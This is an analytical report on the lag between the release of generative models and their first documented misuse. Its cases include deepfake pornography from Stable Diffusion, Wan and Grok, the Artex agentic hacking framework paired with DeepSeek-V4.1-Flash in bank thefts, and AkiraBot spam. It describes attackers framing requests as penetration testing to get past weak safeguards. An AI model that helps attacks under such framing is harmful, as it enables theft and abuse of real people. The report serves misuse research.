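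One objection to filtering is that it achieves nothing while older, unfiltered models remain available. Kamachee and colleagues reply with evidence from online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent even though determined users could still find pirated copies. They add that many people who make fake intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a small obstacle may stop. This is a reasonable argument for removing abusive models from popular websites, but a weaker one for filtering Stable Diffusion 2.0, because the first version was still just as easy to find and many users kept using it. Filtering very probably made version 2 harder to misuse, but it is doubtful that this reduced the number of victims.

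### Open video models

By 2025, open models could produce convincing video, sometimes from a single photograph. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user reacting to sexual clips made from an ordinary picture. "Throw a pic up on Instagram", the user wrote, and within ten minutes people could make fairly realistic videos of the person who posted it.

To find out which models people used for this, the researchers first searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later. They kept those with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, which gave them ten families of models. They then examined more than 50 websites, applications and chat groups, but could not count results on most of them. They chose six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for other content), Civitai, and a site that preserves models Civitai has removed.

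They searched each site for the name of every model and calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the non-sexual results. If the first share divided by the second is above 1, the model appears more in sexual content than its general popularity would predict. Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the following shares.

| What the researchers counted | Wan's share of non-sexual results | Wan's share of sexual results | Ratio |
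|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive site | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

The most striking figure, 94 per cent, is the least informative, because it compares only the four families whose videos could be counted on Civitai, and Wan's share of the non-sexual videos was almost as high. The Reddit figures are better evidence of a particular link between Wan and sexual content, but Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from Stability AI, had an even larger share of the sexual results there, at 45.5 per cent.

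The study's exact Reddit ratios deserve little weight, although Wan was clearly among the main tools for sexual video in late 2025. The main results give ratios of 2.54 for Wan and 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion, but a footnote comparing the open models with a hosted one gives 1.39 and 1.04. The study does not explain the difference. Its short search terms could also have matched unrelated posts, since "Wan" is a common surname.

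A more basic limitation is that the researchers counted all sexual content, consensual or not. They assumed that models used more for consensual content are also used more for non-consensual content. They relied on this assumption because searching for non-consensual images would have raised ethical and legal problems, and because people make and share those images in secret. They noted that some models specialise in cartoon characters, which could weaken the assumption, but saw no sign that this distorted the results for these ten models. The assumption is plausible for comparing models, but it can't be used to work out how many victims there were or when the first was targeted.

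For that reason, Wan can't be given a lag in the sense used for the other models. Alibaba's technical report on Wan 2.1 appeared in March 2025, and the researchers collected their data that autumn. Heavy sexual use was therefore well established within about eight months of the report. Given what happened with Stable Diffusion, somebody had very probably made a video of a real person without consent long before then.

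Alibaba said in one sentence of its report that it had scored all its training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details and got no reply. Either the filter missed a good deal of sexual content or users restored the missing ability by fine-tuning, and it is impossible to tell which without more information from Alibaba. In either case, a developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough to predict a long lag between release and misuse.

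### Grok

One of the largest waves of sexual deepfakes came from a hosted system rather than an open-weight model. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can call on it in public posts. In late December 2025 they began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026.

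The technology news site 404 Media had already reported, by 20 November at the latest, that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. The lag between the feature's launch and its first misuse is therefore shorter than the December date suggests.

xAI had chosen to allow sexual content in Grok's video generator, which Kamachee and colleagues describe as almost unique among leading hosted models. It had the same means of control that OpenAI had with DALL-E 2, and it could still use them after the abuse began. X did limit some of the images after a public outcry, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

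## How soon were code models misused?

In late September 2026, an attacker began stealing customer data from South Korean financial companies with an automated hacking tool that ran mainly on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model on 10 September, so the lag is at most four weeks and probably between 11 and 20 days. Investigators could identify the model only because the attacker had left files on servers that anyone could browse. Few misuses of code models can be dated this well, because most attackers are more careful and generated code by itself contains little evidence of which model wrote it.

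### Why generated code is hard to trace

A code model is a language model trained on many computer programs as well as ordinary writing. Many programmers first encountered one in 2021, when OpenAI introduced Codex and GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as its user types. General chatbots now write code too, so the term covers almost any capable language model used for programming.

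The victim of a hacking attack may see only missing data or a strange login and may never obtain the program responsible, whereas someone who receives a fake portrait has the portrait itself. If investigators do recover the program, it has often been compiled, or translated from the programmer's text into machine instructions. Compiling usually discards the comments and many of the names, where an author's habits would be easiest to see.

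The purpose of a request is just as hard to establish. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester and a criminal can enter the same prompt, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish them. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers favour DeepSeek's Flash models partly because these show no obvious safeguards when a request is presented as penetration testing. Attackers may also try to pass off their attacks as legitimate testing to their victims. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, warns that hostile traffic can carry labels such as "authorized" or "security-scan".

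A lack of reported misuse of an early tool would be weak evidence that nobody misused it. A criminal who accepted Copilot's suggestions in 2021 would have produced a program that looked much like any other. Talk on criminal forums can't make up for the missing reports, since it isn't evidence of an attack.

Surveys of criminal services also don't establish when misuse first caused harm. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 cases, which identified eight language models behind services that wrote phishing messages, built phishing websites or produced code to exploit flaws in other software. This is good evidence that such services were traded, but a service can open long before or after its customers first harm somebody. WormGPT, for example, had paying customers and a known launch month but no dated attack.

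By 2025 there was better evidence of real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among that year's examples of AI giving attackers meaningful help. This was about four years after Copilot appeared, but that is a poor estimate of the lag because the newer models were far more capable and earlier misuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

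### From writing code to running attacks

When a chatbot writes code, the user still has to run the program, read the error message and come back with another question. An agentic framework automates this exchange. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the framework sends it to a language model along with a list of available tools. The model proposes a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next command. The cycle continues until the model reaches the goal or stops without reaching it.

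Artex, the framework in the South Korean case, works broadly like this, with tasks split among several specialised agents. It has no language model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. The FBI reports that some attackers using Artex went from picking a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours.

Misuse through a framework can be easier to date than misuse through an ordinary chatbot, because a framework needs a settings file that names the model and may keep a history of what the model did. If investigators find those files, they have much better evidence than the style of the code provides.

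A developer calling himself "Autumn-27" published Artex on GitHub and said it was for authorised testing. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The FBI reports that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended on 8 October, when the developer withdrew the code, they began around 30 July. A release that close to the end of the month might explain the disagreement.

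Criminals and other attackers were using Artex by the end of August, so the lag for the framework is at most 61 days if it was released in July, or 30 days if it was released in August. Artex only directs models that other people have made, so its lag resembles one counted from the launch of a convenient application and is not the lag of any model.

The withdrawal did not stop the code from spreading, because other programmers had already copied it. Some had adapted it, and there was also a paid version. In early November, the security company Censys counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Some may not have belonged to criminals, but the count also excluded any panels behind a firewall.

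Martin (2026) recalls in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that language models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real companies' systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These were accidents, so they don't count as first misuses. But they were strong evidence, before the autumn's attacks, that models could break into systems outside a laboratory.

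### The South Korean thefts

The security company CrowdStrike described the thefts on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Its researchers had connected the attacks to one internet address. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the server at that address hosted a copy of Artex and an open folder with Chinese instructions for penetration testing. A document in the folder led the researchers to a second server, in Hong Kong, where they found more settings files and records of the attacker's conversations with AI systems.

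The attacker used Artex mainly to look for weaknesses and break into particular services, including a page where financial brokers checked the progress of loan applications and a system that let a bank's employees work from their phones. Shinhan Bank reported that a breach had affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000. The FBI puts the total at about 67,000.

CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The evidence that the attacker used AI is much stronger, because it comes from the attacker's own files. It is less certain how much of the wider wave of breaches this one person or group carried out. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that the full extent of the breaches was unconfirmed.

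If "late September" means the last ten days of the month, the thefts began 11 to 20 days after V4.1-Flash came out. The attacker might have connected the model only after the campaign started, but must have done so by the time CrowdStrike published its findings, so the misuse began at most 27 days after the release.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artex published, July 2026 | First known misuse of Artex, by August 2026 | at most 61 days |
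| Artex published, July 2026 | South Korean thefts begin, late September | 52 to 91 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash released, 10 September 2026 | South Korean thefts begin, late September | 11 to 20 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash released, 10 September 2026 | CrowdStrike publishes its findings, 7 October | 27 days |

The role of the other models is less clear. Headlines and summaries mentioned Claude, and Coker writes that the attacker asked it to help find Telegram groups that traded in Korean data. But many of the recovered records came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the attacker had also used it to run GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6. A Claude Code record is therefore not proof that a Claude model wrote the answers. Calculating a lag for Claude from this case would require checking which model was connected in each session.

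### Did the attacker need the weights?

Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports that anyone could download V4.1-Flash's weights under a permissive licence. DeepSeek also sold access to the model through its API. CrowdStrike's published findings, as the news reports describe them, do not establish whether the attacker used the downloadable weights or the API.

The hosted route seems more likely. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, more than the Llama model for which Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimated a cost of $200,000 in chips alone. According to DeepSeek (2026), only 8 billion parameters are active when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. This greatly reduces computation, but a computer serving the model still has to store all the parameters.

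Hosted access, by contrast, cost very little, so a thief who could use it had little reason to buy a rack of processors. An agent repeatedly sends the model the same instructions and history, and DeepSeek charged much less for text it had recently processed. Its off-peak prices per million tokens were $0.003 for this repeated text, $0.15 for new text and $0.60 for output. An attack that used 100 million repeated tokens, 10 million new ones and 5 million of output would cost $4.80 ($0.30 + $1.50 + $3.00), or twice that at peak times.

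If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have noticed and closed the account. In that case, the open weights would not have contributed directly to this theft, although they may have kept prices down by letting other companies offer the same model. If the attacker used another company's hosted copy, the open release was essential, but the attacker still didn't have to run the model themselves.

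Hosted services also make the lag between release and first misuse harder to interpret. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, it retired the earlier V4-Flash and temporarily sent requests for it to the new model. Anyone already using the hosted V4-Flash for attacks would have begun misusing V4.1-Flash that same day, without changing a setting and perhaps without knowing. A lag of zero days would reflect DeepSeek's upgrade schedule, not how quickly criminals adopt new models.

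Providers also have less control over a hosted model when someone misuses it through another person's account. Greig describes an Amazon investigation into groups that used Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. Blocking a stolen key cuts off one supply of computing, but the name on the account is the victim's.

### The rise in autumn 2026

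South Korea was one of many targets. CrowdStrike reported in late October that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model for espionage (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a different group, aligned with the Chinese state, that tried to use Artex to reach software companies' customers through the companies themselves. Wiz, the security company where McCarthy and Ramati work, also linked nine October incidents at AI developer platforms to the same trend.

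On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about AI hacking frameworks. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the use of hacking frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. Artex was the most prominent framework, but the NCSC named five others.

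On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) still reported no rise in exploitation to match the number of weaknesses being discovered. It was another three weeks before the NCSC dated a rise to September.

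These statements may both be true. AI-assisted attacks could have grown from a small base while the total number of attacks stayed about the same, if some attackers changed tools. The evidence may also have reached the NCSC late, because victims took time to investigate and report the attacks. In either case, finding no general rise in October would have been weak evidence that attackers were not using the new tools.

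In its 13 November notice, the FBI traced Artex campaigns back to at least August. In its 5 December notice, it traced AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure back to at least October. The second notice covers more tools but perhaps fewer kinds of victim.

Some of the apparent growth may come from defenders getting better at recognizing Artex. In its ordinary form it is easy to spot, because it sends requests in rapid bursts and sometimes puts "artex" in the label that identifies the program to a website. Once companies had published those signs, defenders could search their records for them. An attacker who changed the label or used a slower framework would be harder to find, and the NCSC expects that future tools may be stealthier. McCarthy and Ramati wrote in late November of "explosive growth" over the previous three weeks. But Wiz sells protection against these attacks,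 and I would want monthly counts made by the same method before relying on that description.

### Which open release came before the rise?

Artex came out in July or August and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Both fit the timing, since they preceded most of the period in which the NCSC saw the increase.

Attackers were using Artex in August, before V4.1-Flash existed, so they must have first connected the framework to an older model. The FBI found that models from the DeepSeek Flash family were the most common on attackers' copies of Artex, so V4-Flash may have been used in the earliest cases, though a hosted model from another company would also have worked. No dated case names V4-Flash, so it has no lag as this report defines it.

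The new model may still have made the rise steeper. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash outperformed the larger V4-Pro, though Franzen judged that the early outside evidence supported a claim of good value for money more than a clear lead in ability. Low prices matter a good deal to an attacker whose agent tries thousands of things that fail. But Artex was spreading during the same weeks, so the dates alone can't separate the two effects. The settings files on seized or exposed servers could, because they show which model each server used. More of the blame would belong to V4.1-Flash if attacks jumped mainly from servers that had switched to it, and to Artex if they grew at the same rate whatever model was connected.

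I suspect the framework mattered more. Attackers connected it to several models, and removing any one would have left close substitutes. The NCSC's point about resellers also suggests that open weights were only one of several sources of cheap access.

### How much harm can old methods add?

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A defender of open release could argue that the marginal risk is small, since a person with the same tools could have done the same things.

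The argument overlooks the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues model the risk from a type of attack with four quantities: how many people attempt it, how often each of them tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. In the simplest version, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *N* · *f* · *p* · *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *f* the attempts each makes in a year, *p* the probability of success and *D* the damage per success. Suppose a framework doubles the number of attackers and triples their attempts, but the newcomers are clumsy and the probability of success falls by half. Expected damage still triples (2 × 3 × ½), although nobody has invented a new method.

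The FBI similarly describes Artex as letting people with little expertise attack several targets at once. The NCSC also says the frameworks search exhaustively and run cheaply at scale. It warned that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

Murray and colleagues applied a fuller version of the model to nine kinds of attack in 2025, before Artex existed. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine, and all four quantities contributed to the increase across the set. The estimates rest more on judgement than on observed attacks. Nine security experts estimated one scenario twice, with a discussion in between, and language models simulating experts produced estimates at a larger scale. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage, and the language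 models usually predicted smaller increases in these than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

A cheap framework would probably change those uncertain quantities the most. The South Korean files show that one attacker could combine a new model with a new framework within weeks, but estimating the added harm would require counting attackers and attempts before and after each release.

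## How much of the lag is delay in noticing?

In the few cases with good dates, noticing and reporting the misuse took from about a seventh to more than four-fifths of the time between a model's release and the first public report. The delay was short when people posted the results publicly and long when each victim saw only a small part of the operation. Misuse of a downloaded model is especially hard to notice because no company has a record of what people ask it to do.

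### The three parts of the interval

The time *T* from a release to a public report of misuse is the sum of three shorter periods:

*T* = *a* + *d* + *p*

The lag, *a*, is the time from the model's release to the misuse. The detection delay is *d* + *p*, where *d* is the time from the misuse to its discovery and *p* is the time from discovery to publication.

If a source dates the act, a delay in noticing it does not affect the lag for that act. The delay matters when only the report's date is available, because then *T* is known but *a* is not. It also matters when an earlier misuse went unnoticed.

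Publication can come long after discovery. In the fraud against the British energy company, the gap (*p*) was about five months. Most sources don't date the discovery separately, so the table combines *d* and *p*.

| Case | Release to act | Act to public report | Detection delay as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs and the 4chan clips, 2023 | about 6 days | about 1 day | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the South Korean thefts, 2026 | 11 to 20 days | 7 to 16 days | 26 to 59% |
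| GPT-4o mini and AkiraBot, 2024–25 | 45 to 74 days | 191 to 220 days | 72 to 83% |
| StyleGAN and Katie Jones, 2019 | 20 to 34 days | 95 to 104 days | 74 to 84% |

These shares probably understate the usual delay, because they come from four cases that somebody noticed. The misuses that take longest to notice are the most likely to be missing from any list. For example, a list compiled in December 2026 can't include a misuse from November that takes six months to notice.

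### AkiraBot

AkiraBot is a program that posts advertisements through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. They promote a dubious service that promises to raise a site's search ranking. The program targeted more than 420,000 sites and posted successfully on at least 80,000, according to *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

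The program copies the text of a website. It sends the text to GPT-4o mini, a small model hosted by OpenAI, with an outline of the advertisement and an instruction to act as a "helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model returns a message that mentions the business and what it does. Every message is different, so a spam filter that looks for repeated text won't catch them. Other parts of the program imitate a human visitor's browser, get past CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and route the traffic through changing internet addresses.

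OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) dates the model's release to 18 July 2024. The oldest files from the spam program AkiraBot have timestamps from September, which gives a lag of 45 to 74 days. This lag is uncertain because the timestamps date the files, not the messages, and the September version may have used a different OpenAI model. SentinelLABS also found a comment from 2023 that matched one of the program's templates, so the spam began before GPT-4o mini was released, and the model probably improved an existing business.

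The abuse went unnoticed by OpenAI for somewhere between four and seven months. Goodin (2025), in *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, wrote that OpenAI did not notice it for "(at least) 4 months". Those four months, from the September files to logs in archives from January 2025, are the period in which the program reached its first 80,000 sites, not the time OpenAI took to find it. SentinelLABS described the activity as continuing up to its own report on 9 April, and OpenAI disabled the spammers' key after hearing from the researchers. Because SentinelLABS did not date its message to OpenAI, it is impossible to say how much of the total was time to discovery and how much was time to publication.

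OpenAI had a record of every request during those months, but the requests looked like ordinary marketing work. The suspicious activity, such as defeating CAPTCHAs, happened on other computers. The bill would not have stood out either. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so if each of 420,000 messages took 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, the whole campaign cost about $100.

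The recipients, by contrast, could see that a message was spam, and some complained in one-star reviews on Trustpilot. But nothing in a single message showed that a language model had written it or that hundreds of thousands of other sites were targets. SentinelLABS could link the spam to OpenAI because it had the program's files, which contained the OpenAI keys and the logs.

### What each kind of source can date

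| Source | What it can date | What it seldom shows |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's logs | Requests to a hosted model | What the user did with the output |
| Platform takedowns | The creation, posts and removal of accounts | Which model produced the content |
| Victims and insurers | The act, and often its discovery | Which model was involved, if any |
| Journalists | Publication, and sometimes the act | Earlier cases that nobody reported |
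| Forum monitoring | Talk about a tool, and its sale | Whether anyone has used it on a victim |
| Recovered tools and files | The model's name and when it ran | Attackers who leave nothing behind |

A provider's logs are the best source for when a misuse happened, but they are poor evidence of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia and probably run from Cambodia. What the scammers typed into ChatGPT suggests that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

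Providers also rely on outsiders to tell them where to look. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. OpenAI began investigating a Russian-linked operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already publicly described. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In cases like these, the evidence may be in a provider's logs for some time before anyone searches for it.

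Each AI provider sees only its own part of an operation, and social media platforms see a different part. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several models, including some who had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently intended for other companies' systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network of fake accounts on X, created in late 2025, that X appears to have suspended without OpenAI's help. X could see that the accounts were fake, while OpenAI could match some of their posts to text ChatGPT had generated. OpenAI published the connection in June 2026, at least five months after the accounts appeared.

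Once a provider has found misuse, it decides whether and when to tell the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and was published on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. An operation stopped on 31 August would therefore have become public after 10 days, and one stopped on 1 December after 283 days. There may be good reasons to wait, such as an ongoing investigation, but a reader who takes the publication date for the date of the misuse could be wrong by most of a year.

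Anthropic also warns that the cases it published are not typical, since it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report is therefore useful for finding a first example of a type of misuse, but a poor guide to how long ordinary misuse goes unnoticed.

### Misuse of downloaded models

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the requests stay on that computer. Investigators have to rely on the model's output, files they recover from the user, or what the user tells them.

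Noticing misuse can involve a lot of luck, as one of OpenAI's cases from 2025 shows. In mid-October, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online, though few people had seen them.

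Other reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT described a much larger programme of online harassment, and one claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the user had edited the reports by hand, OpenAI would probably not have seen the claim. The lag can't be calculated from the claim because it includes no date for the first use of either model against a person.

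Some people use open models through companies that host them, and those companies can keep logs much as OpenAI does.

The number of reported cases is a bad way to compare misuse of open and hosted models. Providers can publish the misuse they find on hosted models, but nobody can do the same for downloaded ones, so publishing makes hosted models look worse than they are by comparison. Much of the misuse of both kinds stays hidden if providers say nothing. Sexual images are a partial exception, because the people who make them often discuss their tools openly.

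### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In March 2023, just after LLaMA leaked, many experts expected a surge of scams and disinformation. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were sceptical. They pointed out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that slightly less capable open models, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, but that there did not seem to be any documented cases of malicious use apart from a research study.

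Narayanan and Kapoor considered whether malicious use was common but unreported, and thought it unlikely because other kinds of misuse had been easy to find. Students were cheating on homework, machine-written stories had swamped a science-fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. They called these uses non-malicious because the people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to harm the recipient.

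They also explained why malicious use might really be rare. Spammers can already write messages easily, and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for them. Some spammers make their messages less persuasive on purpose, so that only the most vulnerable people reply. A better writing tool would not help them much.

The argument from silence depends on how likely a malicious use is to become public. Suppose there were *n* malicious uses and each had an independent probability *q* of being documented. The probability that none of them was documented is

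(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 50 uses and a *q* of 10 per cent, the chance of no reports is about 0.5 per cent, so silence would be strong evidence that there had been fewer uses. If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 61 per cent, so silence is more likely than not. With 1,000 uses and the same *q*, it falls to about 0.004 per cent. The absence of reports was therefore much better evidence against a wave of malicious use than against a few dozen cases. Even so, these calculations may overstate the strength of that evidence, because they treat the cases as independent. If nobody can tell which phishing emails a model wrote, sending more of them does not make a report much more likely.

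*q* was probably lower for malicious use. A magazine editor who suddenly receives hundreds of poor stories will look for a cause and has no reason to hide what they find. Someone who loses money to a convincing email may never ask whether a model wrote it, and the sender won't tell them. The known cases of cheating are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most individual cheats were never caught, even though people knew that cheating was widespread.

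Some contrary evidence was already public. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) had reported that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, though it gave few details. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that much of this was spam, which they counted as non-malicious, and that GPT-3 was a hosted model. Still, OpenAI knew of hundreds of attempts that outsiders could not have listed, which makes under-reporting more plausible than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. GPT-4chan, probably built on GPT-J, had also appeared nine months before their essay.

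Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they could be wrong and said people should reconsider the risk if no malicious misuse had been reported a few months after the LLaMA leak. WormGPT went on sale three months after the leak and apparently found paying customers, although nobody has tied it to an attack with a known date.

No large criminal campaign that used GPT-2 or GPT-J before March 2023 seems to have come to light since. Those who said there had been no wave of misuse were probably right. They had weaker grounds for dismissing under-reporting, because a smaller amount of hidden misuse would fit the evidence as well as none.

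The essay also called on companies that host language models to publish audits of how people used and abused them. OpenAI began publishing regular threat reports about a year later, more than three and a half years after it first offered GPT-3. These reports describe selected cases, while an audit would also have to include how many requests the company examined and how much misuse it found among them.

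### What the incident collections record

Calculating a lag requires knowing the model involved, its release date and the date of the misuse. Collections of incidents contain hundreds of cases, but the two largest studies discussed here were designed to answer other questions, and neither records release dates.

Marchal and colleagues found their 191 cases by using a program that gathers material from millions of news sites, blogs and social media accounts, and by searching manually for keywords. Two of the researchers read each report and noted the tactics involved and, when the report included these details, who was responsible, their goal, their target and the tool they used. The published tables group the cases by tactic, goal and type of output, such as text or audio, not by model.

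Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it, whereas people review the entries in the other two. For each incident they recorded the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. They did not systematically record which model was used, but they noted that every "nudification" tool they could identify was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

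Malicious use played a part in 198 of the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report did not say what had happened, so some of the recorded harm is hypothetical. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. This is reasonable for a study of possible harms, but an entry coded this way can't count as a first documented misuse until someone checks the original report.

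Both collections contain mostly misuse that the public can see. Only three of the 499 incidents involved generated code, so few that Li and colleagues merged them with text. When Marchal and colleagues counted tactics by goal, they found 66 instances aimed at swaying opinion and three aimed at cyberattacks. Criminals may have used models for hacking less often at the time, but reporters are also more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a stolen password. Marchal and colleagues note that companies may also keep what they know private, and Li and colleagues add that people have reason to conceal unauthorised use of AI at school and at work.

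Misuse that builds up gradually is also hard to record in a database that treats each incident as a single event. AkiraBot's operators sent hundreds of thousands of messages over several months, and no single message would have seemed worth reporting.

A researcher could look up the missing release date for any incident where the model is named, but the collection might still not include the first misuse. The reports that Marchal and colleagues collected begin 132 days after the release of Stable Diffusion, which people misused within two days.

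## How long is the lag overall, and what makes it short or long?

The case histories include seven open models whose first misuse came after release and can be roughly dated. People misused four of them within about five weeks. This sample makes the lag look shorter than it is because it leaves out models that abusers ignored. When thirteen such models are added, more than half the releases still have no recorded misuse after 17 months, so there is no median lag to report. The cases also can't show whether lags are getting shorter, but they are more useful for testing explanations of why lags vary. People seem to take up a new model quickly when it does something they already wanted to do, does it better than their current tool, and is easy to switch to.

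### The cases in one table

The table below grades the evidence for each case. Evidence is strong if a public source dates the act and there is good reason to connect it to the model, moderate if one of those points is doubtful, and weak if no source describes a particular act against a real person. Weak cases may show only that people likely to misuse a model were interested in it, which falls short of what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use.

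The ElevenLabs case counts as strong because of the link in one 4chan post, although Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI* that no user said outright which tool had made the clips.

Counts of sexual content could not date the first misuse of Wan 2.1, one of two video models new to the list, but a news report comes closer. Alibaba (2025) announced the model on Wednesday 26 February 2025, and 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* puts the release a day earlier. By Wednesday, Civitai had versions of Wan adapted for pornography, and somebody had shared a clip made with one of them in a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography. The clip came from Civitai, which bans non-consensual material, so it may well have shown an invented person. The evidence for a one-day lag is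 therefore weak.

According to 404 Media, members of that community already liked HunyuanVideo, an open model from the Chinese company Tencent. One member recalled that it had come out in December, but added a question mark. If so, the model's lag is at most 87 days.

| Model | Access | Released | First documented misuse | Lag in days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping code | open | about December 2017 | celebrity pornography, November 2017 | −59 to −29 | moderate |
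| StyleGAN | open | 4–9 February 2019 | fake LinkedIn profile, March 2019 | 20 to 34 | moderate |
| GPT-2 | open | February 2019 | student's essays, by April 2020 | 62 to 448 | moderate |
| DeepNude | open (application) | 23 June 2019 | fake nude pictures, June 2019 | at most 7 | weak |
| GPT-J | open | 2021 | GPT-4chan, by 8 June 2022 | at most 523 | moderate |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | open | 22 August 2022 | sexual images of celebrities, August 2022 | at most 2, perhaps −5 | strong |
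| HunyuanVideo | open | about December 2024 | non-consensual pornography, by February 2025 | at most 87 | weak |
| Wan 2.1 | open | 25 February 2025 | clip in a Telegram channel, 26 February 2025 | at most 1 | weak |
| VibeVoice | open | 25 August 2025 | unspecified, by 5 September 2025 | at most 11 | weak |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 10 September 2026 | South Korean thefts, late September 2026 | 11 to 20 | strong |
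| GPT-3 | hosted | June 2020 | Reddit bot, 2020 | at most 213 | moderate |
| ElevenLabs | hosted | 23 January 2023 | celebrity voice clips, January 2023 | at most 6 | strong |
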